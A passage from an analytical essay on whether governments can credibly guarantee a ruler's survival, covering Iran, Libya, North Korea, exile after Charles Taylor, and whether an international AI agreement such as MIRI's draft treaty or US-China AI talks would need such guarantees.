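American officials told reporters that Iran had been preparing to fire missiles before any American attack or at the same time. Rubio also gave a reason much closer to Powell's model of a commitment problem. "This is the weakest they've ever been," he said. "Now is the time to go after them."

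Iran's regime outlasted Khamenei. On 8 March the clerics who choose the supreme leader selected his son Mojtaba. President Masoud Pezeshkian, whose residence was among the first reported targets, was still in office in November.

### Iran asks for a guarantee

In June, Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, approved "despite reservations" a deal Trump had signed to end the war, and the United States lifted its blockade of Iranian ports, according to The Straits Times' *Iran’s supreme leader says he approved deal as US lifts ports blockade* (2026). Trump suggested that he could meet Khamenei if it helped to make a deal, RFE/RL's *Trump Says US Will Win 'Militarily Or On Paper'* reported. Weeks later, after both sides had resumed strikes, Trump declared the ceasefire over, according to RFE/RL's *Trump Says US Agrees To Further Talks With Iran*.

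In November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, said that Tehran wanted an agreement that would ensure "no further war", and that it needed guarantees of Washington's seriousness before talks went further. He also insisted on keeping enriched uranium in the country. Trump replied that Iran did not want a deal acceptable to him, according to The Korea Times' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026). In *Can Iran break its own deadlock?*, the commentator Al-Mustafa says he thinks Iran's leaders fear that each concession would lead Washington to demand another.

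On 1 December Trump said that he was no longer looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form". He also said that he was not seeking a change of leadership in Iran but that it would be fine if one happened, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says US is not looking for an agreement with Iran* (2026). This falls well short of a negative assurance, because he did not promise to stop attacking. An American naval blockade and clashes at sea were continuing, according to Business Standard's *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war* (2026).

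### What Iran's case can show

Nobody had guaranteed the survival of Iran's rulers, so no such guarantee was broken there. After the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran went far beyond the deal's limits, and it was no longer keeping them when the United States attacked. By early 2026, Washington also cited missiles and armed groups.

The case does show that an American president can abandon a detailed agreement that the other side is keeping. It also shows that negotiating doesn't protect a ruler from attack, since Iran was in talks before both wars. A future ruler would have reason to ask for some protection at the start of negotiations, before he gives anything up.

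One could conclude from the war that Khamenei should have built a bomb. Robert Litwak, a scholar of the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes, told Sanger and Troianovski that the United States was at war with Iran, which was on the threshold of nuclear weapons, while "placating" North Korea's dictator, who can strike the American homeland. Victor Cha, a former White House adviser, thinks the war has shown North Korea that it was right to pursue nuclear weapons.

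A finished arsenal would probably have made an attack on Iran much less likely. But North Korea's artillery and neighbouring China also help protect it, so the bomb is not the only difference between the two countries. Like Ukraine in the 1990s, Iran would have been in most danger while it was still trying to build a usable arsenal, with Israeli and American intelligence watching closely.

### Comparing the promises

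The table lists these cases alongside the earlier ones. It includes Russia's protection of Assad to show how a patron's help differs from an enemy's restraint.

| Who promised | To whom | Against what | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1962 | Soviet Union | An invasion of Cuba, on conditions that were never met | No invasion by November 2026, but years of covert attacks and new threats |
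| Russia, United States and Britain, 1994 | Ukraine | Attack and economic coercion by the three powers | Russia invaded. The United States and Britain did not |
| United States, 2001–2003 | Qaddafi's government | Regime change, in spoken assurances | American aircraft bombed his forces in 2011, and rebels killed him |
| Britain, 2006 | Libya | The use of force | Britain joined the 2011 campaign |
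| United States, 1993–2018 | North Korea | Attack, in the clearer texts | No attack, but North Korea built an arsenal |
| United States, 2013, tacitly | Assad's government | Strikes over the August 2013 attack, if Syria disarmed | Limited strikes after new chemical attacks. Rebels drove Assad out in 2024 |
| Russia, from 2015, in practice | Assad's government | Defeat by the rebels | Russian air power helped save him, but not in 2024 |
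| United States and five other powers, 2015 | Iran | Nuclear-related sanctions | The United States reimposed them in 2018 |

This table can't support a reliable success rate. The cases are few, and they are well known partly because they involved a crisis or a dramatic fall. Quiet bargains that held are easier to overlook. The promises also differ too much to count together, since one covered an invasion, another covered sanctions and some were never written down.

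The result would depend heavily on the definition of success. North Korea counts as a success if the promisor only has to refrain from attacking, but as a failure if the ruler must also give up his weapons and keep power, because it never disarmed. Cuba is hard to classify under either definition because the weapons belonged to the Soviet Union and Castro had not agreed to the bargain.

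## What does protecting a ruler cost other people?

Foreign governments that keep a promise to protect a ruler can harm the people he rules, who have no part in the negotiations. The governments may have to stand aside while he attacks his opponents, or he may use their help against protesters. Rulers elsewhere may also conclude that building a dangerous weapon is a good way to get protection.

### Repression and the responsibility to protect

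If foreign governments have promised not to help rebels, a ruler has less reason to compromise with his opponents. He may hold out for decades, especially if advanced AI makes it harder to overthrow him from within. But the promise could also lead him to treat critics less harshly, since a ruler who no longer fears foreign plots has less reason to see every critic as a foreign agent. There are too few past cases to show which effect is larger.

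A promise of non-interference can also clash with the responsibility to protect, which UN members adopted at a summit in September 2005. They agreed that every state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also said they were prepared to act together through the Security Council, case by case, if a government manifestly fails to do this and peaceful means are not enough. The agreement did not oblige any state to send troops, or allow any state to use force without the Council's approval.

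Nine months later, Britain signed its letter to Libya. The letter made an exception for force that the Security Council approves, which kept the two commitments compatible but left Qaddafi unprotected in 2011. Without that exception, Britain would have had to stay out of any operation to stop a massacre in Libya, and perhaps veto it.

### Do guarantees reward the wrong rulers?

Protecting people from the consequences of a risk can encourage them to take more of it, which economists call "moral hazard". If weapons programmes earn survival guarantees, a ruler might start one just to have something to trade. Such guarantees would also be unfair to the many governments that never sought a bomb and were never offered one.

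But a ruler who starts a programme to get a guarantee has to stay in power until the deal is made. Suppose he has an 80% chance of staying in power without a programme, and a guarantee would raise it to 90%. If only rulers with programmes get guarantees, starting a programme improves his chances only if his risk of being overthrown before the deal is below about 11%, because an 89% chance of lasting until the deal multiplied by a 90% chance of surviving after it is about 80%. The limit is lower still if he might never get an offer.

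For a ruler whom powerful countries already distrust, the risk is probably well above that, as Iran's experience suggests. It could be lower for a ruler with a strong patron or a technology that is easy to hide. Moral hazard therefore seems a real but limited problem for nuclear weapons, and most rulers who seek them have other reasons.

One remedy is to offer the same promise to every government that shows restraint, as the United States did when it promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a ruler who can already count on the general promise gains nothing when a negotiator repeats it, as North Korea found in 1993.

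### Why a narrow promise may still be worth making

The best reply to these objections is that more people may die if the bargain fails than if the ruler is protected. Suppose a guarantee makes it ten percentage points more likely that two countries avoid a war that would kill 500,000 people, which saves 50,000 lives on average. To cancel this out, the guarantee would have to create a 10% chance of an equally deadly massacre that outsiders would otherwise have prevented.

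This comparison leaves out who bears the risk. The people saved from the war may be mostly foreigners, while the victims of the massacre would be the ruler's own subjects, who never agreed to the exchange. One can reasonably object to that even if fewer people die overall.

But a ruler who keeps his weapons may also deter other countries from rescuing his subjects. Few governments would send aircraft to help a revolt in North Korea while Kim Jong Un had dozens of warheads, so a promise to stay out would take away little protection that North Koreans can count on now. Libyans had more to lose from such a promise, because Qaddafi was years away from a bomb when he gave up his programme.

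The objections also apply much less to a promise not to invade than to a promise to keep a ruler in power. A government that promises only not to invade can still impose sanctions, publish evidence of the ruler's crimes, take in refugees and refuse to sell him weapons. Propping him up would make it partly responsible for what he does, as Russia became when its air force fought for Assad. But a promise not to invade isn't enough for a ruler who mainly fears a revolt.

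### Exile and the arrest of Charles Taylor

Negotiators can also offer the ruler exile instead of continued office. Exile has an advantage over an amnesty at home because his former opponents can't easily reach him abroad. Idi Amin of Uganda, whose regime killed several hundred thousand people, fled in 1979 and later lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until his death. Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti went to the French Riviera, and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii on an American military aircraft.

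Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, expected something similar. His forces had committed widespread atrocities in the civil wars in Liberia and Sierra Leone. In 2003 he agreed to give up power in return for refuge in Nigeria. Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, announced he would not hand Taylor over to an international court.

Human rights groups then pressed Nigeria to hand Taylor over, as did Western governments, some of which had helped arrange his exile. George W. Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until Nigeria gave Taylor up, and in 2006 it did. The UN-backed Special Court for Sierra Leone later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

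Krcmaric (2014), in *The Price of Justice*, uses Taylor's case to explain why exile has become less reliable. A former ruler is of little use to his host, so even mild pressure can make the host give him up. Foreign governments can't fully solve this by promising during a crisis not to prosecute, because they or a court may decide otherwise after the ruler has left. Taylor's victims had a strong claim to see him tried, but the next ruler offered exile had good reason to doubt the offer.

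### Did prosecutions change rulers' use of exile?

In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018), Daniel Krcmaric, a political scientist at Northwestern University, tested whether rulers have responded to this danger. He compared the periods before and after 1998, when British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator. It was the first time a foreign country had arrested a former leader for international human rights crimes. Krcmaric found that leaders who had presided over atrocities used to go into exile at almost the same rate as other leaders, but since 1998 they have been about six times less likely to do so.

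In *The Price of Justice*, an early draft of this research, Krcmaric counted each year of each leader's rule from 1960 to 2010 as one observation, with 5,257 before 1998 and 2,224 afterwards. He classed a leader as "culpable" from the year state agents began a campaign that intentionally killed at least 1,000 noncombatants. He controlled for the intensity of any civil war, attempts to overthrow the leader, democracy and the country's alignment with the West in UN votes.

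The draft estimates the gap after 1998 at seven times rather than six. Both estimates are imprecise because few leaders go into exile in any given year. Given the draft's standard errors, the reduction in the odds of exile could be anywhere from about 35% to 98%.

Krcmaric also searched for the year in which culpable leaders' use of exile changed most sharply and found it was 1997, the last year before Pinochet's arrest. He found no gap between culpable and other leaders from 1989 to 1997, which suggests that the end of the Cold War does not explain the change. Governments also agreed on the treaty for the International Criminal Court (ICC) in 1998, the year of the arrest. Krcmaric gives the treaty less weight because it took effect only in 2002 and the court has no police force of its own. But rulers could have noticed both events, and their effects are hard to separate.

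If culpable leaders are afraid to leave, civil wars might last longer. The draft finds that after 1998, wars under such leaders ended at about half the rate of other civil wars. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on exile, because the estimated rate for such wars was also lower in the earlier period, and the difference between the two periods could be due to chance.

The threat of prosecution may also save lives. In his dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), Krcmaric reports that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before, though other changes in world politics may explain part of the drop. He argues that the threat deters rulers who want to keep exile as an option, but also gives those who have already committed atrocities a reason to keep fighting.

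Michael Gilligan, another political scientist, reached a more hopeful conclusion. In his formal model, the ICC deters some atrocities without keeping any brutal ruler in power longer. Krcmaric replies that this result depends on hosts being able to shelter a ruler without any downside for themselves. Nigeria's experience with Taylor supports Krcmaric on this point.

Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright checked this with a different measure, whether dictatorships became democracies after neighbouring countries prosecuted human rights abusers. In *Another Follow-Up to Sikkink* (2011), they expected such prosecutions to make a transition less likely. In *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival* (2015), they found this only in personalist dictatorships. They argue that in other regimes, the dictator and his supporters have a better chance of protecting their interests after a transition,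 for example through a party that survives it.

Their result supports Krcmaric's general idea but suggests that it doesn't apply to every autocrat. The result also matters for disarmament, because Way and Weeks found that personalist rulers are the most likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The rulers other governments most need to bargain with may therefore be the ones most afraid of a trial.

### Assad's refuge in Russia

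*Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Krcmaric, 2018) names Bashar al-Assad among the brutal rulers who clung to power rather than go into exile. Assad fled only in December 2024, as rebels were taking Damascus. His flight may have spared the city a last battle, but it came after 13 years of war.

Russia can also resist pressure to hand over a former ruler much better than Nigeria could. It is not a member of the ICC, it has a veto in the Security Council, and it was already under heavy Western sanctions when it took Assad in. Vladimir Putin has himself been under an ICC arrest warrant since 2023, so he has little reason to help set a precedent for trying former presidents. A ruler who has committed atrocities can still find refuge, but he needs a patron that can withstand such pressure.

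Russia can still withdraw its protection. If it wanted something badly enough from Syria's new government, it could offer to hand over Assad, who has no army to resist.

Exiled rulers can also destabilise politics at home and increase conflict, according to *I’ll Be Back?*, an article by Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch. A ruler's departure does not protect the people who stay, either. In June 2011, Justice in Conflict's *Before you go Supporting Exile for Gaddafi, Beware of What You Assume* asked what would guarantee that the rebels would not commit atrocities of their own after Gaddafi had gone.

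### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration in Shenzhen that covered both nuclear risks and the immunity of state officials. In the third of the four points in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), the presidents called state consent and "respect for immunities of State officials" matters of "paramount importance", and agreed that the ICC and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction". In the fourth, they promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

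The presidents listed the immunity clause, nuclear talks, UN reform and fuel supplies in the same way, and they did not make immunity and the nuclear talks depend on each other. This weakens the case for seeing the clause as a personal benefit for Putin in exchange for the talks. According to VOA, all three governments published the same four points, with no timetable for any of them and no measure to limit the court's powers or change a case.

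China and the United States also had their own reasons to want the clause. China had told the court's members that sitting heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have absolute immunity from criminal jurisdiction. The United States, which had already sanctioned the court's judges and prosecutors, sanctioned the court itself in October 2026. American pressure had grown since the court issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister (News, *UN defends International Criminal Court as ‘crucial’ for international justice*, 2026).

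Defence24's *APEC 2026* nevertheless considers the immunity clause the only one of the four that is more than a stock phrase. It explains that "state consent" here means a court should not try nationals of a country that has not accepted its authority. That rule would benefit Putin because Russia has not accepted the ICC's authority.

The declaration gives him little protection in practice. None of the three countries belongs to the ICC, and they cannot release its 125 members from their obligations to the court. Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

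The presidents also did not say whether they meant sitting officials, former ones or both. China's earlier statement concerned people still in office. Immunity that ends when a ruler leaves office would not have helped Taylor after he stepped down, and it may discourage exile by giving rulers another reason to stay.

### Promises with exceptions

A government that wants to reassure a ruler without abandoning his people could promise not to attack him unless he commits mass killing. This might deter some atrocities, since he would lose his protection by ordering one. But somebody has to decide whether he has broken the condition. If that government decides, the ruler may suspect that it will use any crackdown as an excuse to attack. If the Security Council decides, a permanent member could veto any finding against a ruler it supports, so only rulers without such a backer would risk losing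 their protection. Independent investigators would be fairer but might take months to reach a finding.

The exception would also give rebels who need foreign air power an incentive to provoke a massacre, or to exaggerate one. A ruler who had already triggered the exception would have no protection left to lose by killing more people.

The exception also makes the promise less valuable to the ruler. In the earlier example, he accepted the deal if he was at least 50% sure that the other side would honour its guarantee. If the exception removed a third of the guarantee's protection, he would have to be 75% sure. If it removed half, he would have to be certain. A violent ruler would expect to lose more of the protection than a peaceful one, so the exception would put off the rulers it was meant to restrain.

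Exile without office avoids some of these problems, because outsiders don't have to keep the ruler in power or stand by while he kills. It works best as insurance within a disarmament deal, since a ruler who has already left can't order disarmament. In the same example, a safe refuge available only under the deal was worth 6 to the ruler, and he needed 5 to accept, so he would have to be at least 83% sure that the host would keep him.

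After what happened to Taylor, few rulers with a record of atrocities could trust a host that depended on Western goodwill. The host could exclude such rulers, which would make the offer easier to defend but useless to those most afraid to step down. It could instead take them in and refuse every request to hand them over. That would reassure them more, but their victims would never see them tried, and other rulers would have less reason to fear a trial.

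## Would an AI agreement have to protect rulers' private benefits?

Since protecting a ruler can do his subjects so much harm, negotiators should offer it only if he would otherwise refuse a deal worth having. An AI agreement, meaning a deal between governments to limit, pace or share advanced AI, may not need such an offer. Kim Jong Un relies on his warheads to deter an invasion, but probably no ruler yet relies on advanced AI in that way.

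### Safety, control and wealth

A ruler might want safety from foreign overthrow, control at home, and a share of AI wealth for himself or his supporters. An AI agreement could threaten any of these, but foreign governments can supply some of them much more easily than others.

| What the ruler wants | How an AI agreement could threaten it | What a foreign government could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety from foreign overthrow | A rival that cheats could gain a large military advantage | A promise not to attack, and restraint in its own AI development |
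| Control at home | Inspectors and informants could learn the regime's secrets, and the ruler would forgo new tools of surveillance | Narrower inspections and a promise not to help his opponents, but little protection from his own officers |
| A share of AI wealth | Limits on AI could hurt companies that he or his supporters profit from | Money, chips, access to markets or a stake in a joint project |

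Wealth is the easiest private benefit to supply from abroad, but it may not reach the people who could block the deal. Local officials in China gain from the growth, investment and prestige that a successful AI lab brings. A payment to Beijing would not compensate a provincial leader who lost his lab unless Beijing passed some of the money on.

The agreement itself would create some of these threats. If a ruler objects to the inspectors, negotiators can change what the inspectors are allowed to see. That might weaken verification, but it would not require anyone to promise to keep him in power.

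### What the proposals offer

Three proposals show what governments might be asked to sign. None of them, in its main terms, promises anything about regimes or rulers.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The treaty would halt work towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until someone could build it safely, which might take decades.

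The draft limits how much computing anyone may use to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and signatories would ban runs above 10²⁴. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the 10²⁴ limit to train its R1 model. Signatories would also move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.

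A council made up initially of the United States and China would govern the agreement by consensus, so either could block a decision. If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, signatories could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack the facilities involved. A country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

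None of the fifteen articles described in MIRI's *Summary* promises anything about who governs a country. The closest provision to a negative assurance is a duty to end an attack once the forbidden work stops. That would give a ruler who complied some protection, but only from attacks made under the treaty.

Scher and colleagues also suggest attracting hesitant countries with "benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use". They do not specify there whether "security" means, for example, a defence pact or help against cyberattacks.

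*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. It would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and require licences for large models. National regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" would enforce the rules and could shut down training runs, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies.

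In China, a regulator with those powers and real independence would be a rival to the Communist Party, which has little reason to create one. China's civil nuclear industry suggests an alternative, in which regulators inside Party-led ministries work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement for AI would remove one threat to the Party's control without the need for a guarantee. However, no Chinese regulator could stop the country's leaders from cheating, so the agreement would depend heavily on outside inspectors.

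Inspections could even strengthen a central government. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. An AI treaty could give Beijing a similar reason to inspect labs that local officials were protecting.

Under the third proposal, known as "chips for safety", the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips in exchange for China committing to stronger safety measures. Singer (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Washington should reject any such deal. He also considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

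This is an ordinary side payment to a country. The chips would make China stronger, and it could then abandon its commitments, a risk Jackson and Morelli identified in payments between rivals. China may also have little interest in the chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence, because China was building its own.

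### The state of US-China talks

The two governments have agreed on much less than any of these proposals would require. Their first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, made little progress. Singer recounts that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death").

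On 20 September 2026, in talks with China, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip export controls out of the proposal. According to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Within a week both governments had announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence".

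In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But hours before he and Donald Trump left for Asia, Washington restricted remote access to advanced American chips. Chinese companies had been using this access to get around export controls. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported that Bessent had pushed for the restriction for months.

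Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

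The next day Trump announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The governments had scheduled another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue begins"). It was unclear in early December whether that round had happened. The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi were likely to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

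As publicly described, these understandings include no limits on training, no inspections and no promise about either regime. Trump and Xi agreed to draft an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Such a plan could include promises of non-interference, but its contents are not yet known.

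The next steps under discussion are also fairly modest. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("The China-US AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), suggests discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Neither leader would give up much in an agreement on alerts or testing, so the fact that nobody has asked for a survival guarantee is weak evidence about what they would demand for a long halt.

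### The case for a guarantee

Inspections are a plausible reason for a ruler to want a guarantee of survival. MIRI's draft agreement would give whistleblowers a confidential way to report violations to an international body. It would also let signatories request inspections at short notice, and commit the United States and China to using their own intelligence agencies to check compliance. An authoritarian government would have to let its engineers pass secrets to foreigners and promise not to interfere. Inspectors might also discover which ministries or security services use a data centre, and for what.

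Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Their draft agreement reduces the risk by letting inspectors examine data on site under supervision. A ruler might still want a promise that other governments would not use the information against him. Qaddafi also resisted inspections in 2003.

The AI that a ruler gives up might also have helped him stay in power. A dictator depends on police, soldiers and censors, who can refuse orders or join a coup. More capable AI could do some of their work and help him monitor those who remain. Scher and colleagues list mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression among the dangers of advanced AI, but a dictator might see them as benefits.

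However, their agreement would leave existing AI in use, so a government could keep monitoring its citizens with today's systems and would give up only what later systems might add. More advanced AI could also make a ruler dependent on the few people who controlled it, which would be a drawback for a ruler who worries about coups.

A third reason is the danger of falling behind a rival. If the United States secretly continued its AI work while China stopped, Chinese leaders might fear that the Americans would gain the means to overthrow them. Scher and colleagues cite the possibility that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and encourage a first strike. But a survival guarantee is a poor answer to this fear, because a government willing to break an AI treaty in secret would probably break the guarantee too. Good inspections of American data centres would protect Chinese leaders better.

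### The case against a guarantee

The United States and China would keep their nuclear weapons under an AI agreement, so neither would become as easy to attack as Libya did after it disarmed, unless AI had already become essential to its defence. The agreement could even make their nuclear deterrents last longer by halting the development of AI that might defeat them.

The other side's restraint would also protect a ruler. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their agreement. That loss would benefit Xi, who would no longer have to worry about what the United States might do with a larger lead. He could also check American restraint through inspections, which he could not do with a promise to leave him in power.

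Both leaders also have reason to fear AI itself. Xi told Trump that their countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". The Chinese concern also has technical work behind it. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has tested models for extreme risks, and that a co-founder of the American company Anthropic said the lab's results resembled his company's.

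Even a purely selfish ruler has reason to avoid an AI that nobody can control, because he could lose his office and his life along with everyone else. In the earlier example, racing was worth 80 to the ruler and the plain deal 75, so he refused the deal. Suppose racing also carried a 10% chance of losing everything to an uncontrolled AI, and the deal removed that danger. Racing would then be worth 72, and he would accept the deal without any guarantee. Any such risk above about 6% would change his mind.

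Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. That risk would motivate a ruler to hold back only if he believes the estimate and believes that his own restraint would reduce the danger. If his rivals would build the same system anyway, stopping alone gains him little, so the agreement is meant to get them to stop too.

Public statements are weak evidence of how much Trump or Xi would give up. VOA reported that in Shenzhen, Trump also called the technology "almost completely good" and said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Neither leader has accepted a limit that would slow his own country's companies.

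### How China differs from Libya

Qaddafi gave up weapons that might eventually have deterred an invasion, while the governments he negotiated with gave up none of their own. Under an AI agreement, China would keep its deterrent and the United States would accept the same limits on AI, so the imbalance that made Qaddafi ask for a promise would be much smaller.

China also has a veto in the Security Council, so the Council could not authorise a campaign against it as it did against Libya. Under MIRI's draft, China would have a similar power in the agreement's own council. Washington had spent years trying to remove Qaddafi before it bargained with him. Trump, by contrast, met Xi three times in 2026 and sought his cooperation on trade.

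An American offer to leave Xi in power might do harm. It would imply that the United States had thought about removing him, and Chinese officials might take it as a threat. A general promise by both governments not to interfere in each other's politics would be less insulting but vaguer.

Smaller signatories could be closer to Libya's position. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring nearly every other country into the agreement, with sanctions if necessary. Most of those countries have no nuclear weapons, and they would have no veto unless they joined the council. Their rulers might reasonably fear that an attack on a suspected data centre would grow into a campaign to overthrow them, as the mission to protect civilians did in Libya.

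MIRI's draft partly addresses this concern. Signatories would have to explain an attack publicly and limit its harm, and the council would review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. A promise not to pursue regime change during such an attack would be a useful addition, and it would be much narrower than a promise to keep the ruler in power.

However, the ruler would not necessarily lose his bargaining power after complying. If his data centres had served banks and hospitals, giving up some of their chips would not make his country easier to invade. He would have a stronger case for a guarantee if he had relied on AI for defence.

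### Elected leaders

No foreign government can guarantee an elected leader's tenure, because voters decide whether he stays in office. A promise to influence them would be election interference. The US Constitution also limits Trump to two terms, so he cannot be president beyond January 2029.

Elected leaders still have private benefits to protect. The Los Angeles Times reported that Trump was reluctant to jeopardise a technology boom increasingly central to the American economy. Major technology companies have lost nearly $1 trillion in market value in a single trading session. A long halt to AI development could do more damage, and voters with pensions or jobs at stake might blame the president who agreed to it. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

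Restraint could also win votes, and a leader whose voters want it does not need a foreign government to reward him for it. KJZZ reported that voters from both parties showed in the 2026 midterm elections that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

Foreign governments can make an agreement more popular, for example by buying farm goods or cutting tariffs, which are both already part of US-China trade talks. They can also help a leader's reputation. Trump brought up his quest for a Nobel Peace Prize while reporting on his trip to China, and members of foreign governments can nominate him for it. Such benefits may matter to a president who can't run again, but foreign governments can't guarantee them, because a Norwegian committee awards the prize and American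 voters judge his trade deals for themselves.

### Which payment is missing?

By the acceptance condition derived earlier, the payment a ruler needs depends on whether the deal would cost him mainly safety or private gain.

An AI agreement would need to guarantee the ruler's survival if it would otherwise leave him more vulnerable to the governments proposing it. This could apply to the leader of a small country who had been counting on AI to defend it. A promise not to attack would then help to the extent that he believed it, but it would not protect him from a coup.

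If a ruler feels safe under the agreement but he or his supporters would lose a fortune, the agreement needs to compensate them. A share in a joint AI project might cover the loss, and a foreign government could provide it without protecting the ruler from anyone. The compensation has to reach the people who can block the agreement, such as company owners or provincial officials, and it should not give them the means to restart the AI race.

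Neither payment is needed if the ruler expects to be safer when everyone stops. This could be true of both Xi and Trump if they come to believe that uncontrolled AI threatens them personally and that inspections would catch cheating. Their actions suggest that they still value the race highly, perhaps because they doubt the danger, distrust each other or want the wealth at stake.

Rulers have reason to overstate what they need, so negotiators could start by offering a ruler inspections that reveal as little as possible about anything except AI, then add economic benefits if he still refuses. If he turns those down too and asks specifically for protection from foreign attack, his demand for a survival guarantee is more credible.

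## Could a survival guarantee in an AI agreement be believed?

If China's leaders asked for a promise of survival in exchange for limits on AI, they could judge it by what American officials have already told them. Since 2022, those officials have said several times that they do not want to change China's political system. Beijing has welcomed these statements but does not seem to rely on them.

### What Washington has told Beijing

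In a public speech in May 2022, Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said, "We do not seek to transform China's political system." The Washington Times (2022) reported that in the same speech he called the Communist Party under Xi Jinping "more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad".

Joe Biden went a little further when he met Xi in Bali that November. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali* (2022), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports him saying that the United States "respects China's system, and does not seek to change it". The White House (2022) left this pledge out of its own account, though it included Biden's concerns about Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong. Beijing probably did not invent the pledge, since Blinken had already said much the same thing. But a Chinese official who wanted to hold Washington to it would have to cite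 Beijing's own record.

The two governments' accounts differed in the same way after Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, when Biden had two months left in office. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints both, and only the Chinese one contains the pledge.

The American pledge that the United States "does not seek" to change China's system comes closer to a regime-survival guarantee than anything Ukraine received in Budapest. In Bali, Xi spoke of the Party's leadership and China's socialist system together, so a promise to leave the system alone is in effect a promise to leave the Party in charge. It does not protect Xi himself, because his colleagues could replace him without changing the system. Like the American assurances to Libya, the pledge describes current policy and does not bind later presidents.

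Xi said in Bali that he took Biden's assurances very seriously, but that Washington needed to honour its commitments "with concrete action". In Lima he warned more bluntly that a United States that "always says one thing but does another" would undermine trust. He also named "China's path and system" as one of four red lines, according to Xinhua's *Xi says U.S. must not cross four red lines* (2024). An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reads his words as partly frustration with Biden and partly a warning to Donald Trump, who had abandoned many agreements in his first term. Xi may have been sincere, but complaining about broken promises is also an easy way to seek better ones.

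### From Biden to Trump

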